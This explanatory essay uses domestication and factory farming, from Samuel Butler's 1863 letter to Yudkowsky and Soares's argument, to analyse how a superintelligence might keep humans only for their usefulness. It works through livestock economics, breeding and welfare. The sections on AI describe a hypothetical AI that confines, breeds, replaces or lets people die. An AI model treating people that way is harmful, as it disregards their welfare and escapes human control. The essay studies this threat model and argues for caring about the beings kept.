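# Domestication and factory farming as models of AI keeping humans for use

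## What the comparison claims and where it comes from

The idea that machines might one day keep humans as humans keep animals goes back at least to 1863. On 13 June that year, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his twenties who ran a sheep station in the province and later became a novelist. Writers on AI now use the same comparison to ask what would happen to people if they were useful to a superintelligence, meaning an AI system or group of systems far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Humans keep billions of animals because they are useful. Many of these animals live badly, and none decides how it lives or dies.

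### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

Butler wrote less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and he treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving as plants and animals had. He thought the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Humans were advancing this evolution by giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day, and Butler expected that ability to do for machines what intellect had done for people. He predicted that, over the ages, humans would find themselves "the inferior race".

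At that point, he wrote, people would stand to machines as horses and dogs now stand to people. He presented this as good news, because humans would continue to exist, and even improve, and would probably be better off domesticated than in their present wild state.

Butler was optimistic because machines would need people to build new ones, fuel and repair the working ones, and turn the dead ones into something else. He argued that if Great Britain were cut off from foreign trade and every animal except man died, the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines without humans would be as badly off or worse. People depend on their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep and on the whole treat them kindly (Butler even thought that meat-eating had made animals happier), so he thought it reasonable to suppose that machines would treat people kindly too.

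This arrangement would last only until the machines developed "reproductive organs" and no longer depended on humans for the survival of their kind. Butler thought that was a long way off, although he noted that machines already helped to make machines and that it was in humans' interest to have them do more of it. In today's terms, he was describing self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died.

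Despite making this case for a comfortable captivity, Butler ended by calling for "war to the death" against the machines and wanted people to destroy every one of them. TechSpot, a technology news site, has suggested that he may have been the first to argue in print for stopping technology to keep machines from ruling over people.

Butler recalled in a preface to *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the piece in 1865 for a paper called the Reasoner. By 1872 the material had grown into three chapters of that novel. Erewhon is a country that long ago destroyed most of its machines, and the narrator translates the book that explains why. Its Erewhonian writer repeats the passage on the horse and the dog almost word for word, but attributes it to other people, the "many" who "seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future". He sees their willingness as the danger. In 1863 Butler thought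 it reasonable to suppose that machines would be kind, because they would depend on humans as humans depend on animals. In the 1872 version there is only "reason to hope" so, the machines depend on humans "in a great measure", and they will rule with a rod of iron.

Neither text should be read as a forecast. Some readers took the machine chapters for mockery of Darwin, but Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 that he had only meant to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition. "Darwin among the Machines" is worth returning to for the logic of its argument, in which kind treatment depends on need, and need depends on having no other way to get the same service.

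The argument is weak where it moves from need to kindness. A keeper who needs an animal has a reason to keep it alive and producing, but whether it also lives well depends on what the keeper must spend to get the product. Butler, who knew the horses and sheep of the nineteenth century, assumed that a keeper who needs animals will treat them kindly. Factory farming, the practice of raising animals at high density, usually indoors, to get the most output for the least cost, spread only in the twentieth century. Farmers who keep hens this way need eggs as much as smallholders did.

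### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known modern version of the comparison uses hens rather than horses. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. The book's online supplement includes an essay, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, that works through the comparison step by step.

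The essay is a reply to the common hope that some harmless preference in an AI would lead it to keep people around. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would come to love humans because humans are good at simplifying. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same reasoning in plans by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to make an AI that cares about truth and curiosity, and in the idea that an AI with aesthetic tastes would want human art. They think words like "truth" and "beauty" make the reasoning sound better than it is, so they test it on symmetry, a blander value.

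Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a superintelligence that cared about symmetry would have better options than protecting humans, whose bodies have matching left and right halves, and their factories, which produce many wheels. The atoms in a human body could form far more symmetrical objects, and purpose-built factories would make more of them than human civilisation does. They object to the film *The Matrix* on the same grounds, because its machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity although better generators are possible.

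They then concede this point for the sake of argument and imagine an AI with a peculiar notion of symmetry that ranks humans very highly. Even then, the people alive today would not be the best humans for the purpose, because the AI could clone the most symmetrical person it found or engineer more symmetrical ones. Breeders have done the equivalent with chickens, which a thousand years ago laid eggs more slowly and carried less meat. Some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk.

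People would also lose their freedom, because letting them move around takes more resources than storing them compactly. Hens are still humanity's most efficient way to make eggs, but this did not protect them from farms whose managers cared mainly about the number of eggs and kept them in very unpleasant conditions because that was cheapest. Even cattle farmers who have a closer relationship with their animals decide which of them may mate.

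The arrangement would not last either. Beef takes a great deal of farmland, and several companies are trying to produce it without cows. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if humanity were better at rearranging atoms, there would be many fewer cows, much as there are fewer horses now that engines do their work.

Some people dislike how farms treat hens and press the farms to change because they care about hens at least a little. Wanting cheap eggs would not have led them to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a direct parallel to AI, which they argue would keep people alive, healthy and free only if it cared about people themselves. This reverses Butler's reasoning that need leads to kindness, since they hold that need without care leads to the battery cage.

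The argument is hard to rebut because each step still applies if the previous one is rejected. Someone who denies that better sources of symmetry exist still has to explain why the AI would choose today's humans and why it would leave them free. However, some steps are weaker than others.

The claim that something would always outperform humans depends on how good the AI is at making things. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that synthetic meat is a difficult engineering problem with present technology, and nothing yet outperforms hens. A superintelligence might likewise be unable, for a while, to make anything that outperforms humans in some ability. The argument is therefore strongest for the long run, and it leaves open how long replacement would take.

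Whether a keeper would confine people depends on what it wants from them. Symmetry is a convenient example because a human body stays symmetrical in a box, just as a caged hen goes on laying. A keeper that wanted skilled work or inventive thought might get less of it from people it had locked up, and the most efficient arrangement could then look quite different from a hen house. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the AI should then look for another source altogether, or breed people who tolerate the box. That may be right, but the argument then depends again on the AI's skill at making substitutes.

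### Domestication, farming and keeping for use

Domestication is the process by which a species comes to live and breed under a keeper's control and changes to suit the keeper. The most useful definition here comes from Juliet Clutton-Brock, a British zoologist who studied animal remains from archaeological sites. In 1987 she defined a domesticated animal as one bred in captivity for the economic profit of a human community that has "complete mastery over its breeding, organisation of territory, and food supply" (quoted by Swabe, in *Human Social Evolution and Animal Exploitation through Artificial Selection*).

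Some biologists reject any definition of domestication based on control. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out that 76 to 83 per cent of all dogs live outside direct human control. Human purposes do not explain how domestication began well either. Dry rice farming attracted the wild ancestors of chickens to human settlements, but chickens did not become part of the human diet until more than 500 years later. Lord and colleagues therefore define domestication as evolution in response to a human-made environment, and they call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside such an environment. National Geographic reported that other scientists were unhappy with this definition too. One noted that biology already has a term, "obligate synanthrope", for an animal that depends fully on humans and their surroundings.

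Lord and colleagues' definition of domestication cannot apply to people, because it requires a nonhuman organism and a human-made environment. One could adapt it to ask whether people might come to depend on surroundings that AI systems maintain, which could happen without anyone confining them. Clutton-Brock's definition fits the question that Butler and his successors raise more closely, because under it, a kept being loses its choice of mate, its freedom to move and its ability to feed itself.

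Farming is narrower than domestication. Javanaud and Poore (2026), in *Defining a Farmed Animal*, propose that an animal counts as farmed when three conditions all hold: humans sustain or grow it under their control, they keep it primarily to produce material goods, and they do so primarily for profit, economic security or sustenance. A dairy cow meets all three, but an ox that pulls a plough provides a service, so they class it as a service animal, along with sheepdogs and cats that catch rats. Most of what people could offer a superintelligence, such as physical work, would also be a service. Hens are a better-studied case of what cost-cutting does to a kept animal, but they differ importantly from the ox because they are kept for eggs, which are a material good.

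Keeping a being for use means maintaining it for what it yields to the keeper, rather than because the keeper cares about it. Daly (2019) sorts domesticated animals into those kept for companionship, food and work. Keeping for use covers the last two, so it includes both the hen and the ox.

A family dog is not a farmed animal in this sense. Javanaud and Poore observe that people quite often keep companion animals for the animals' own sake. Farms slaughter hens once their laying is no longer profitable, while a family that loves its dog does not plan to kill it when it stops being useful. Whether an animal is farmed depends on why it is kept, not on its species or the building it lives in. On Javanaud and Poore's account, a cat kept for company becomes a farmed animal if its owner starts keeping it mainly to sell the kittens.

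Curiosity is a separate motive, though it is closer to use than affection is. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that keeps humans as relics because it wants to preserve its own history. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another essay in the supplement, they suggest that such an AI might preserve human brains, or store a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged, without keeping anyone alive and well. A curious keeper values what it can learn from a being, so it loses its reason to keep the being once it has learned this or found a more interesting subject. Affection is for the being itself, so only affection gives the keeper a reason to care how the being's life goes.

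### What the comparison can and cannot support

Farmed animals are good evidence that when a far more powerful party wants only what a being provides, and nobody with power cares about the being itself, the powerful party will alter it, confine it or stop keeping it whenever that lowers costs. The evidence is strong because farming is done on such a large scale and because it doesn't require malice, since few people who buy eggs wish hens any harm.

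Whether an AI would want anything from humans is a separate question. People want eggs because they need to eat. An AI's preferences would come from its training, so the history of poultry is not evidence about them. Yudkowsky and Soares also separate the two issues. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, the index to this part of their supplement, they name two relatively central points: that almost every problem has a more efficient solution than humans, and that an AI would probably not care about people even slightly. The hen house illustrates the first point, but the second needs its own argument about how developers build AI systems and what those systems come to value as a result.

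Yudkowsky and Soares use the farm comparison to argue that even a world in which an AI had some use for people would probably be a bad one. They mostly expect a superintelligence to kill humans outright. The people who make the comparison do not use it to predict a human farm, and it gives no probability of one.

Butler thought that humans were creating their successors, which is a further reason for caution about the odds. AI developers choose at least part of what they train their systems to do, whereas farm animals had no part in making the humans who keep them, so the history of farming contains no comparable case.

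## Why useful animals become numerous

A farmer who keeps animals only for what they produce adds animals until one more would cost as much as it brings in. The number of animals therefore depends on demand for the product and the cost of producing it, and the animals' own interests do not enter the calculation.

### How a keeper settles on a number

On a dairy farm with a fixed area of pasture, the first few cows have more grass than they can eat, and each gives milk worth far more than she costs. As the herd grows, the farmer has to buy feed, extend the shed and hire help. If an eleventh cow would add $1,700 a year to milk sales and $1,500 to costs, while a twelfth would add $1,400 to sales and $1,600 to costs, the farmer will stop at eleven.

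The upkeep of a kept being, such as a cow, is everything it costs its keeper: food, space, energy and supervision. Upkeep includes opportunity cost, which is what the same resources would have yielded in their best other use. If wheat would earn more on the same land, a farmer interested only in income will keep fewer cows or none, even if their milk still sells for more than their feed costs.

An eleventh cow may also leave the other ten with less grass, so each gives slightly less milk. She is still worth adding if the value of the herd's total output rises by more than her upkeep costs. Hunger and crowding matter to this farmer only when they lower total output or raise costs.

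When many farmers add cows, the extra milk lowers the price of milk and the extra demand raises the price of feed, until the last cow added earns just enough to cover her cost. More customers, richer customers and cheaper feed all raise the number of animals.

Higher yields per animal can raise or lower the number of animals farmers keep. In China, sows now have more piglets per litter, and the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) expects this to offset government measures to shrink the sow herd, according to 3tres3's *Global pork production and trade set for modest growth in 2026* (2026). Fewer breeding animals can thus supply about the same amount of pork. But higher yields also make the product cheaper, and people may buy so much more of it that farmers need more animals than before.

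A simple model shows which effect wins. Suppose each animal costs *c* a year to keep and yields *q* units of product, and competition drives the price of a unit down to *c/q*. Let buyers want *k* × (price)^(−ε) units, where *k* sets the size of the market and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Dividing the amount they want by the yield per animal gives the number of animals:

N = k × c^(−ε) × q^(ε−1)

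Cheaper upkeep always raises the number of animals kept (N). Higher yields per animal raise N only if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is greater than 1, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in price increases sales by more than 1 per cent. If ε is below 1, higher yields reduce N.

### Animals alive and animals slaughtered

The FAO publishes two measures of animal numbers that are easy to confuse. The stock is the number of animals present in a country on the day of the count, usually near the start of the year (Our World in Data, 2026). The other measure is the number of animals slaughtered over a year.

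People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on FAO data. This was 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. The world produced 374 million tonnes of meat and 100 million tonnes of eggs in 2024, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025).

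Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* gives average slaughter rates by species for 2022, which the table below converts into yearly totals. The figures for living animals are less reliable and show only the rough scale. They come from StudyIQ, an Indian education site that compiles estimates from the FAO and other bodies.

| Animal | Alive at one time, 2025 (StudyIQ) | Slaughtered in a year, 2022 (Our World in Data) | Slaughtered per living animal |
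|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 25–26 billion | about 76 billion | about 3 |
| Pigs | about 1 billion | about 1.5 billion | about 1.5 |
| Cattle | about 1.55 billion, including buffalo | about 315 million | about 0.2 |

The two measures differ because the animals live for different lengths of time. In a stable population, the number alive equals the number born each year multiplied by the average lifespan in years. Three chickens are slaughtered each year for every one alive, which implies an average lifespan of about four months, compared with roughly five years for cattle. The true averages are lower because many animals die before slaughter. The slaughter figures also exclude the male chicks killed by the egg industry, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

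Slaughter can rise while the population falls, so a high slaughter figure alone is not evidence of a growing population. Australian farmers sent more cattle to slaughter in 2025 because they were reducing their herds, according to Agriland's *Why consumers might swap beef for poultry meat in 2026*.

The number of animals also depends on their size. Producing a tonne of meat takes far more chickens than cattle, so a shift in demand from beef to chicken greatly increases the number of animals even if people eat no more meat. Faunalytics found that people slaughtered 4.2 billion ducks in 2024, more than all sheep, pigs and cows combined.

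### Livestock by weight

Biologists often compare populations by biomass, the total mass of a group's living members, because a hen and a cow count equally in a head count. In *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that livestock contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, humans 0.06 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion. They put domestic poultry at about 0.005 billion tonnes, more than twice their figure for wild birds.

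*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates live weight in more detail. It puts livestock at about 630 million tonnes, humans at 390 million, wild land mammals at 20 million (13 to 38 million) and wild marine mammals at 40 million (20 to 80 million). Cattle alone weigh about 420 million tonnes. An animal weighs about six times as much as the carbon in its body, so the two papers' livestock estimates agree closely.

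*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes together. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a summary from the researchers' institute, the Weizmann Institute of Science, puts the growth in domesticated mammals at about 400 per cent and the current weight of wild mammals at about 60 million tonnes. The historical figures for wild mammals rest on limited data.

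The total mass of mammals has grown, so livestock have done more than replace wild animals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) attributes the increase to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and cleared land, which support far more animals than wild habitats did. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that total mammal biomass had risen about fourfold since before many large mammals went extinct, but the prehistoric figure is uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* objects that media and campaign groups have largely ignored this uncertainty.

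A keeper that controls energy and land can raise the limit on a population, and will do so if the extra output is worth the resources it takes. This affects how many people a superintelligence could keep.

### Domestic animals and their wild ancestors

Cattle show the greatest contrast in numbers between a domestic animal and its wild ancestor. They descend from the aurochs, a large ox that once ranged across Europe, Asia and North Africa. The last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627. Domestic cattle now have a greater total mass than any other mammal species, including humans.

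The wild boar, the ancestor of domestic pigs, still thrives. Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that there are about 30 million wild boar, weighing 1.9 million tonnes in total, while domestic pigs weigh about 40 million tonnes. The boar figure comes from a statistical model and includes feral pigs in Australia and North America, so the gap between domestic pigs and truly wild boar is even wider.

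The red junglefowl, the main wild ancestor of the chicken, still lives in the forests of South and South-East Asia. Its domestic descendants probably outweigh all wild birds combined. Our World in Data puts poultry at 71 per cent of bird biomass, although the share could be anywhere from 56 to 86 per cent, depending on how researchers estimate the number of wild birds.

These comparisons make domestication look better than it was, because people caused part of the gap by hunting the aurochs and turning its grazing land over to farms and cattle. Domestic animals did well partly because the people who fed them also made it harder for animals to live outside human care.

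A species can also become numerous without being useful to a keeper. Domestic dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, but many have no keeper and live off human settlements and what people throw away.

### Whether domestication was a good bargain

Some writers see these numbers as evidence that domestication was good for the species. Stephen Budiansky, an American science writer, argued in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) that domestication was an evolutionary strategy that served animals as well as people. Some species found food and protection near human settlements and did better there than in the wild, so on his account humans did not simply capture and subdue them. The chicken's early history around rice fields fits his view of how the relationship began.

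The American food journalist Michael Pollan made a similar case in his essay *An Animal's Place* (2002) and in *The Omnivore's Dilemma* (2006). He observed that cows, pigs, dogs, cats and chickens had thrived while their wild ancestors had not, and he compared North America's 50 million dogs with its 10,000 wolves. Neither writer thought that animals had literally agreed to anything, and Pollan condemned the way factory farms treat animals.

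In *Sapiens* (2014), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari accepts that domesticated animals have become numerous but rejects the comfort that people take from this. Cattle and chickens have succeeded in evolutionary terms, because many copies of their DNA exist, but Harari counts them among the most miserable animals that have ever lived. He argues that a calf that spends its short life in a small box gains nothing from belonging to a species of more than a billion, just as rarity does not make a wild rhinoceros less content.

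Harari applies the same reasoning to people. He argues that farming allowed many more humans to live, but that the average early farmer worked harder and ate worse than the average forager. Researchers disagree about how widespread that decline was. If he is right even about some places, some human populations have already grown while their quality of life fell.

An animal's reproductive success and its welfare do not always rise together. Reproductive success is the number of surviving offspring, or copies of its genes, that the animal leaves. Welfare is how well its life goes for the animal itself. In the wild the two are loosely connected, because hunger, pain and fear usually accompany threats to survival, and an animal that avoids them tends to live longer and leave more young.

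A keeper weakens the connection between an animal's feelings and its reproductive success by doing the work those feelings once prompted the animal to do. The farmer brings the feed, keeps predators out and arranges the breeding. A sow can now be distressed and have many piglets, as long as the distress doesn't reduce her litters. Yet she still has the drives she inherited from wild boar. Harari makes this point about calves, which need to play and be with their mothers even when a farmer supplies everything they require to survive.

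Budiansky's argument explains why domestication could begin and spread, but it cannot show that the animals are well off. A species has no experiences, so only individual animals can benefit from the "bargain". Whether a larger number of lives can make up for poor ones is a separate ethical question. Even if the first animals near human settlements lived better than their wild relatives, their descendants had no say when farming methods changed, and many could no longer survive without people.

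### What this implies for humans

A superintelligence that kept people only for their output would decide how many to keep the way a dairy farmer decides the size of a herd. The number would depend on how much human output it wanted, how much each person produced and the resources needed to keep each person. It would have no particular reason to keep the number near today's population of roughly eight billion.

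At present productivity, the superintelligence would need about 80 million people if it wanted one hundredth of the work that humanity now does. If it wanted ten times as much as humanity now does, and each person's work was worth the upkeep, it would need about 80 billion. These figures illustrate the possible range and are not forecasts, since the number depends on which tasks machines could not yet do more cheaply than people.

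Making people more productive could raise or lower the number the superintelligence keeps, as it can with livestock. One way to do this is AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under moment-to-moment instruction from AI systems. If the superintelligence wanted a fixed amount of work, it could then keep fewer people, but it might want more than before if their higher productivity made many more projects worthwhile.

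The farm comparison is less helpful for predicting how a human population would shrink. A farmer who reduces a herd can profit from slaughter by selling the meat. A keeper that wanted only people's work would gain nothing comparable by killing them, but it would save on upkeep by letting them die or preventing them from having children. Such a keeper would have no reason to support more people than it needed.

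Usefulness also gives no reason to prefer the people now alive. Chicken farmers keep up the size of their flocks while replacing the birds several times a year, and they change to a new breed when it produces more for the same cost. A superintelligence could likewise replace people with others it had bred or engineered for the work, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their symmetry example.

People now alive would have one temporary advantage because they are already grown and trained. A meat chicken is ready for slaughter within weeks, but a child takes well over a decade to become a capable worker. Unless the superintelligence could shorten that time, it would have to rely on existing people until their replacements grew up.

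## How output and cost decide how farmed animals live

A farmer who adds hens only while each new one earns more than it costs to keep will judge spending on their welfare the same way. Clean litter, a vet visit or a bigger shed is worth paying for if it brings in more than it costs. The animals get more care than that only if somebody minds how they live.

### Why some care pays and the rest does not

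Much of the care given to farmed animals is profitable, so even a farmer with no sympathy for them would have reason to provide it. World Animal Protection's *Economics and Animal Welfare* (2014), a set of lecture notes, lists several examples. Healthy animals need fewer drugs and vet visits. When people handle animals gently, the animals grow faster and cows let down more milk. If nobody hits the animals while loading them for slaughter, their carcasses aren't bruised and the abattoir pays the full price.

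The British agricultural economist John McInerney (2002) drew a curve to show where such reasons stop applying. It plots an animal's welfare, as people perceive it, against its productivity. The curve begins at point A, with an animal that nobody farms. Farmers who feed and shelter animals, treat their diseases and keep predators away raise both productivity and welfare, so the curve climbs to its highest point, B. After B, farmers can get more output only by controlling the animals' bodies and lives more tightly, and welfare falls as productivity rises. At point C the strain is so great that the animals cannot survive, and production collapses.

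McInerney argued that if nobody values the animals' welfare, the rational choice is to farm as close to C as is safe, since a heatwave or an infection could wipe out a flock already at its limit. In practice, laws against cruelty stop farmers at a point D, short of C. McInerney thought that most farmers and shoppers would choose a point E, between D and B, because anything worse would trouble them more than the cheaper food was worth.

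In a later article, *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?*, McInerney (2016) called welfare a "free good" in this system. Farmers have to buy feed and land but pay nothing for the animals' distress, so they use up welfare as people overuse anything free.

McInerney expected each further gain in output along the curve to harm the animals more than the last, so farmers near C could give up a little output and improve the animals' lives a lot. He worked through a case in which better conditions raise a farm's costs by 10 per cent. Because the farm's share of the retail price is about a quarter on average, the shopper pays 2.5 per cent more. This is encouraging if shoppers care about the animals, but it also means that a keeper who doesn't care will impose a great deal of suffering for a very small saving.

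McInerney was clear that the curve is a way of thinking and doesn't come from measurements. A single line also makes welfare look simpler than it is, since a change of housing can relieve one harm and worsen another. These limits don't affect the part of his argument that matters most here, which needs only the claim that some ways of getting more output hurt the animal. The evidence for that claim is strong.

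### Crowding a building

Crowding shows how a farmer can profit from harming animals even when the harm reduces what each animal produces. Suppose an egg farmer's building has 1,500 square metres of usable floor and costs $60,000 a year to run, however many hens live in it. Each hen costs $20 a year to buy and feed, and eggs sell for 10 cents each. As the building fills up, the hens compete for feed, injure one another and die more often, so the average number of eggs per hen falls. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

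| Hens | Floor space per hen | Eggs per hen per year | Income | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,500 cm² | 300 | $300,000 | $260,000 | $40,000 |
| 15,000 | 1,000 cm² | 290 | $435,000 | $360,000 | $75,000 |
| 20,000 | 750 cm² | 275 | $550,000 | $460,000 | $90,000 |
| 25,000 | 600 cm² | 255 | $637,500 | $560,000 | $77,500 |

The farmer earns most with 20,000 hens, although each hen lays 25 fewer eggs than she would with twice the space. Going from 15,000 hens to 20,000 adds 1.15 million eggs, or 230 for every extra hen. Those eggs bring in $23, more than the $20 the hen costs. Another 5,000 hens would add only 175 eggs each, worth $17.50, which is less than each hen costs.

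If a breeder produced a hen that laid just as well when crowded, farmers would put more hens in each building, whether or not the new hens minded crowding any less.

Doubling the space would raise the cost of producing an egg from about 8.4 cents to 8.7 cents, which few shoppers would notice, but it would cut the farmer's profit by more than half. A farmer who cares only about profit therefore won't do it unless buyers pay extra or the law requires it.

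An egg farmer wants as much profit as possible from the building, which can differ from wanting as many eggs as possible from each hen. McInerney defined productivity as output per unit of a resource, and on many farms the hen is not the resource in shortest supply. People sometimes defend intensive farming by saying that miserable hens would not lay, but that defence would work, up to a point, only if the farmer wanted to maximise eggs per hen.

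Real farms face the same trade-off. According to the review *Animal welfare and efficient farming*, financial returns from meat chickens rise with the number of birds in a given space, and so do lameness, bruising and scratching. Giving pigs more room is better for them but costly for farmers.

When an animal's behaviour costs money, the farmer can alter the animal instead of its surroundings. Hens peck at each other's feathers, and this can turn into cannibalism. Tilbrook (2015), in slides for a talk on farm animal welfare, put the deaths at 25 to 30 per cent of a flock and the saving from beak trimming at $240,000 for 100,000 birds. Trimming removes the tip of the beak with a hot blade or an infrared beam. It saves some hens from a horrible death, but it injures every hen in the flock, including those that would not have been pecked, and does nothing about the barren conditions that make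 pecking more likely.

Keeping animals outdoors is sometimes cheaper than confining them. Where grazing land costs little, farmers leave sheep and beef cattle outside for most of their lives, because the animals can find their own food and the farmer saves the cost of a shed. These animals can move around and live in groups. But farmers may give them little help when they are lame or giving birth in bad weather, because finding and treating one animal can cost more than the animal is worth. A keeper interested only in output will choose whichever is cheaper, even when that means neglecting some animals.

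### Breeding for output

Housing and feed can raise an animal's output only so far, so farmers also breed animals that produce more. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof's team at the University of Alberta measured how much breeding had changed broilers, the chickens raised for meat, by comparing three strains. Two came from flocks that had not been bred for faster growth since 1957 and 1978, respectively. The third was the 2005 version of the Ross 308, a commercial broiler.

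The researchers split each strain's 180 chicks among four pens of their own, gave all the birds the same modern feed, and let them eat as much as they wanted for 56 days. Because the birds lived under the same conditions, the differences between them came almost entirely from their genes.

| Strain | Average weight at 56 days | Feed per kg of growth, days 0–42 | Feed per kg of breast meat, days 22–56 |
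|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 kg | 28.2 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 kg | 17.0 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 kg | 9.4 kg |

The 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much as the 1957 birds at the same age. The 1957 birds spilled a lot of their feed, so the table overstates how inefficiently their bodies used it, but the saving in feed is large enough to explain why farmers changed breeds. The shape of the bird also changed. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that at five weeks the main breast muscle made up about 9 per cent of body weight in a flock that had not been selectively bred since the 1950s, and nearly 18 per cent in a modern broiler.

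Zuidhof's team measured growth, so their study is evidence about output and not about how the birds felt. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998), the classic review of the harms, draws on more than 100 references about broilers, turkeys, pigs and dairy cows. In one comparison, 9.7 per cent of commercial broilers from 1991 died within 42 days, against 2.2 per cent of birds from a 1957 line. A disorder of the growing leg bone affected 47.5 per cent of the commercial birds and 1.2 per cent of the older line. The two lines came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain the whole difference.

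Rauw and colleagues also report that male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the females' backs during mating. Breeders switched to artificial insemination so they could keep selecting for size. In an outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8 per cent of turkeys from a line bred for weight died, compared with 1.6 per cent from an unselected line.

Selection also changed the birds' appetites. Experiments on chickens suggest that breeding for weight damaged the part of the brain that signals fullness, so heavy lines keep eating until their gut can hold no more. This is useful in chicks that are slaughtered within weeks. But their parents have the same appetite and must live long enough to breed, so farms cannot profitably let them eat as much as they want. Farms ration the parents' feed, which leaves them hungry throughout their lives, and *Role of nutritional and metabolic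 status on the pullet to hen transition* reports that the rationing has become stricter as the birds have come to grow faster.

Rauw and colleagues attribute these problems to how an animal divides its resources. Energy used for growth or milk can't be used to fight infection or cope with stress. Better feed and housing can make up some of the shortfall. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* notes that in dairy cows the problems arise when resources run short, which happens sooner in cows that produce a lot of milk.

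Fast growth does not automatically cause suffering. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, warns against concluding that rapid growth inevitably causes heart failure. Breeders can select for health as well as growth, as Rauw and colleagues recommended. A breeder who wants only output has a good reason to select against defects that kill birds before slaughter, since those birds bring in nothing, but hardly any reason to select against painful legs, since a bird with a painful leg may still reach slaughter weight.

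A breeder may accept more deaths if the survivors produce enough extra meat to make up for them. Of two flocks that begin with the same number of chicks, one loses 2.2 per cent and the other 9.7 per cent, but the second flock's survivors weigh four times as much. The second flock yields about 3.7 times as much meat, so the breeder would choose it.

Raising slower-growing chickens would cost farmers more in feed. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* modelled a broiler that would reach slaughter weight at 56 days, about three weeks later than a conventional one, and would need 27 per cent more feed energy to get there. The same study found that even a bird at the apparent biological limit for growth would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than a conventional one, so breeding has already taken meat chickens most of the way to that limit.

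### Broken bones and hours of pain

Laying hens have a different problem because breeders selected them for eggs, and the calcium for each shell comes partly from the hen's own skeleton. In a 2021 study of nearly 4,800 hens from 40 Danish flocks, Thøfner, Dahl and Christensen found that about 85 per cent had a broken keel, the long breastbone that anchors the flight muscles. Fractures were common both in caged hens and in hens that could roam indoors or outside. Small hens that laid large eggs, and hens that began laying early, were at greater risk.

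A hen with a broken keel usually keeps laying, so a farmer who wants only eggs loses little from a fracture. Delaying the start of laying to prevent fractures would mean fewer eggs. This tests Butler's hope more clearly than the cage does, because the farmer depends on the hen's body and still has little reason to protect it from fractures.

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group founded by Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso, tries to estimate how many hours animals spend in pain and how intense it is, which a count of fractures does not show. Its researchers divide each injury, disease or deprivation into stages, such as the first days after a fracture and the weeks of healing. For each stage, they estimate how long it lasts and how likely the pain is to be annoying, hurtful, disabling or excruciating. They then multiply the hours of pain at each intensity by the share of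 animals affected. For example, if a fracture caused 50 hours of disabling pain and 80 per cent of hens had one, the average hen would spend 40 hours in disabling pain from fractures.

*Quantifying Pain in Laying Hens* (2021) estimates that moving a hen from a conventional cage to an aviary, where hens walk loose on several levels, would spare her 2,313 hours (more than three months) of hurtful pain and at least 275 hours of disabling pain over her laying life. Much of the difference comes from frustration, because a caged hen cannot nest or forage. The paper counts severe frustration as a kind of pain.

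The estimates for broilers are less certain. The group calculated that slower-growing breeds and better conditions together would spare each bird about 33 hours of disabling pain (range 13 to 53). For hurtful pain, the estimates ranged from 99 more hours to 260 fewer, partly because slower-growing birds live longer and so have more time to suffer.

All of these numbers depend on human judgement about what an animal feels. The researchers use behaviour, physiology and the effects of painkillers as evidence, but a hen cannot tell them whether an hour of her pain was "disabling". The method also leaves out pleasure and does not specify how many hours of one kind of pain equal an hour of another. It works best for comparing two ways of keeping the same animal, because many of the errors are likely to affect both estimates.

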